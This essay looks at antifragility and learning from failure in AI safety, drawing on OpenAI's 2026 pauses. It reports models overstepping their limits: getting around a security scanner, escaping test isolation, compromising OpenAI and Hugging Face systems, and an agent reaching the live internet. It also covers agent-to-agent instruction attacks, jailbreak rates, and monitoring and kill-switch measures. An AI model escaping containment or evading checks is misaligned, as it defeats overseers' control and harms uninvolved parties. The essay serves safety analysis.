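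Others might accept a fixed level of risk in return for simpler certification. Jin and Lee answer that rare disasters become almost certain over a long enough period. An event with a 10% chance of happening each year has a 96% chance of happening at least once in 30 years. Aviation regulators therefore demand far rarer failures, and developers of language models can't yet show that their systems fail so rarely.

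A third concern is that reliable systems need caution more than experiments. Jin and Lee agree that developers shouldn't cause failures recklessly. They recommend simulations, small trials and gradual releases, where people can recover from whatever goes wrong. This is sensible as long as the test environment is isolated, but one of OpenAI's test environments wasn't in July 2026.

They also concede that how to steadily close the gap remains an "open problem". Catastrophes are too rare to provide much feedback, the environment can change abruptly, and attackers may adapt faster than the slow loop. Under existing theory, no algorithm can guarantee low enough regret when the changes are completely unpredictable. Jin hopes that real environments have patterns a system could learn, but warns that assuming too much predictability would exclude the surprises the system should prepare for. The regret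 framework therefore gives developers a goal and a rough way to track progress, but no proven method for reaching that goal.

### Rounds of attack and repair

Researchers had tried repeated rounds of attack and repair before chatbots became popular. Adversarial NLI (2020) collected examples designed to defeat models, round after round, and used them to improve the models at natural language inference, the task of judging whether one statement follows from another. Dynabench (2021), an online platform, used examples written by people to keep testing and improving models. Jin and Lee count both, along with industrial red-teaming, as only partial examples of antifragility because all three mostly patch the failures people find and don't necessarily prepare a model for unfamiliar ones.

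AI companies now run similar cycles on systems that act for hours or days. OpenAI describes a model that worked around a security scanner during a long task. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but together the steps led to something staff would not have approved. After incidents like this, the company paused internal use of the model, built new tests from them, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. Monitoring sequences is the more general repair because it might catch a different combination of harmless-looking steps, while a test built from an incident mainly checks whether that kind of incident can happen again.

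Red-teaming can also uncover problems before they happen outside the laboratory. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报, reports that OpenAI used GPT-Red, a system that plays attacker against defender, to show that a malicious instruction could spread from one AI agent to another. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated training and testing. The finding gives developers a chance to prepare but doesn't show that later models resist such instructions.

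The same article reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests. It disclosed three escapes from test environments that a partner had failed to isolate properly. The two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and froze some of its training environments.

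There is little evidence on whether unseen attacks have become harder to carry out. The security firm ControlPlane lists results from a public arena where people try to get round models' safety training. Attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o, 3.7% against o1-mini, 1.9% against o1 and 3.6% against o3-mini. The newest of these models, o3-mini, did only slightly better than GPT-4o and worse than o1. The figures don't isolate the effect of repairs, because the models differ in size and design and the attackers may have improved.

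A better measure would be how much effort new testers need to find a kind of failure that the developers haven't seen, before and after a round of repairs. If testers with equal skill and time found ten new kinds before the repairs and only three afterwards, the repairs would probably have helped beyond the original cases. None of these accounts includes such a comparison.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

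The July incident began during an internal test of the models' hacking ability, for which OpenAI had reduced their safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

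OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the first repairs in August. The company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, strengthened the isolation of risky work, and extended monitoring to many more training runs and tests. The monitoring took a lot of computing power, about a fifth as much as the activity it covered. OpenAI also told staff to pause any activity that seemed to cross a critical security boundary, unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

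On 20 September an agent tested these repairs. It was working on a search task with a stored copy of the web, but found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe. In Jin and Lee's terms, the gap existed in the true environment but not in the perceived one.

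OpenAI's safety case had also correctly assumed that monitoring would catch a successful attempt. The monitoring system detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. But staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a "kill switch failed", which may explain some of the delay.

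OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. Brotli's developers released a corrected version, so organisations uninvolved in the incident also benefited.

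OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the system that resulted. Here are the main changes, with the details from 日本時事新聞:

| | Rules in August | Incident on 20 September | Rules in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Stronger isolation for risky work | Agent reached a public chatbot | No internet connection during frontier training |
| Detection | Alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing | Within 15 minutes | Monitoring whenever a frontier model runs, with an automatic stop if it reaches the internet |
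| Stopping | Pause if staff can't rule out a breach within 30 minutes | After about two and a half hours | Model output ends within 35 seconds of an order |

The 35 seconds starts with an order to stop, while the two and a half hours includes the time people took to decide, so the two aren't directly comparable. If detection took 15 minutes and people then needed half an hour to give the order, an agent could still act for about 45 minutes. The automatic stop should remove most of that delay for a confirmed connection to the internet.

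Some of these repairs could also help with escapes that don't resemble the last one. The new halt system, called Control Room, works on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher's program having its own stop function. Frontier models also stop if Control Room itself fails. OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the containment, and a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

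Changing the models' behaviour seems harder. The training run involved in the September incident already penalised this kind of behaviour, according to 北京商报. OpenAI abandoned the run and planned a new one with more measures to keep the model on task. In its November rules, OpenAI accepts that alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) can't yet prevent harm by itself at the research stage, so the rules rely mainly on isolation and monitoring.

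In the narrow sense, OpenAI was resilient, since training stopped and then resumed. It plausibly also benefited from the incidents, because an escape in July led to better monitoring and the escape in September led to a faster way to stop. But there is no control, and the September incident was different and milder. In a pilot review, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research also found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but Reuters reported in October that the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

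Counting incidents wouldn't settle the matter either, because better reporting and monitoring can raise the number of known incidents even while the systems become safer. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company introduced a new process for staff to report problems. A fairer test would be to rebuild the July and November environments in simulation, put the same model in both, and give independent testers the same amount of time to look for new ways out of each.

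OpenAI doesn't consider the work finished. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but describes matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power as an aspiration. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to pause training again as AI develops.

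### Losses that end the learning

After September, OpenAI still had its staff, records and computers, so it could learn from the failure. The people involved in a disaster could not learn from it if it killed them all or permanently took control away from them.

Falling regret can hide this danger. Suppose 100 companies each have a 5% chance of being destroyed every year, while the survivors keep reducing their smaller failures. After ten years about 60 remain, all with falling regret. A researcher who studied only those companies would conclude that failure had made them stronger.

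How quickly the risk falls also matters. If every release of a new model carries a 1% risk of an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 releases is 63%. If the risk instead starts at 1% and halves with each release, the total chance is only about 2%, however many releases follow. Half of that 2% comes from the first release, before there are any failures to learn from, so caution at the start can matter more than a good repair process.

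In *Preparing for Black Swans*, Jin accepts that deliberate exposure is dangerous where errors are irreversible, and recommends using failures that people can safely correct. He also suggests that Taleb's separate treatment of losses and gains could help refine his own regret-based definition. A limit on the worst loss, like Taleb and Douady's, would improve it, because an average of past gaps doesn't reveal a small chance of ruin.

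Developers can learn something about disasters from near misses and simulations. In late September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the July incident was still the most severe the company had seen, according to Condon. It harmed another company, but people could investigate and repair the damage. Near misses are an unrepresentative sample, though, because somebody noticed them in time, and monitoring might miss the next serious failure.

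One company can also learn from another's failure. Jin and Lee suggest an AI version of CVE, the public list of known software vulnerabilities, though they acknowledge that publishing a weakness can help attackers before everyone has fixed it. Sharing lessons could even make up for the loss of a whole company, if the damage didn't spread beyond it.

### When everyone relies on the same predictions

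Failures that stay contained can make a larger group stronger. *A blindspot of AI ethics* (Loi and van der Plas, 2020) gives the example of restaurants. Most new restaurants soon close, which hurts their owners, but the survivors and their imitators give diners better and more varied food. The paper quotes Taleb's condition that one owner's failure must not affect others.

They fear that AI could weaken this process. Predictive models learn from past data, so organisations that use them to avoid mistakes favour whatever has usually worked. If most organisations do this, fewer people try unusual things, and society has fewer chances to benefit from rare successes.

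In one of their imagined cases, a manager at the games company Atari rejects the young Steve Jobs because software trained on past high achievers ranks him last. In another, Alexander Fleming follows a system that recommends the research most likely to appear in a leading journal, and has his bench tidied without noticing the mould that would have led him to penicillin.

These stories are weak evidence, since Loi and van der Plas chose them knowing how well the real versions turned out. They leave out the unusual applicants who would have failed and the discoveries that prediction makes possible. Still, a simple calculation supports part of the argument. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of rejecting a brilliant but unusual applicant. The chance that ten employers all reject the applicant is 35% if they use ten independent models, but 90% if they all use the same one. Three aircraft detectors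 that all fail in the same glare have a similar problem.

The choice of applicant also depends on what the model predicts. If an ordinary applicant has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to the company, and an unusual one has a 2% chance of being worth 1,000, their average values are 9 and 20. A model that selects the applicant most likely to succeed would choose the ordinary one. A model that estimates average value would choose the unusual one, but only if it had enough data on rare successes. Loi and van der Plas accept that some machine-learning methods explore more, and blame short-sighted market incentives and an excessive ethical focus on preventing harm rather than the technology.

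A society could miss some lucky discoveries and still withstand shocks, so losing these gains isn't quite the same as becoming fragile. But Loi and van der Plas also argue that unplanned diversity helps societies recover from unexpected disasters. If they are right, relying on the same predictions everywhere could make society more fragile as well as less inventive.

AI safety has a similar problem if every company uses the same tests and monitors, because a failure that escapes one company's checks will probably escape the others' too. Outside red teams help most when they think differently from the developers. But the case for tolerating more errors is much stronger for hiring and research than for agents that can break into other companies' computers, because those agents' failures harm people who never agreed to take the risk.
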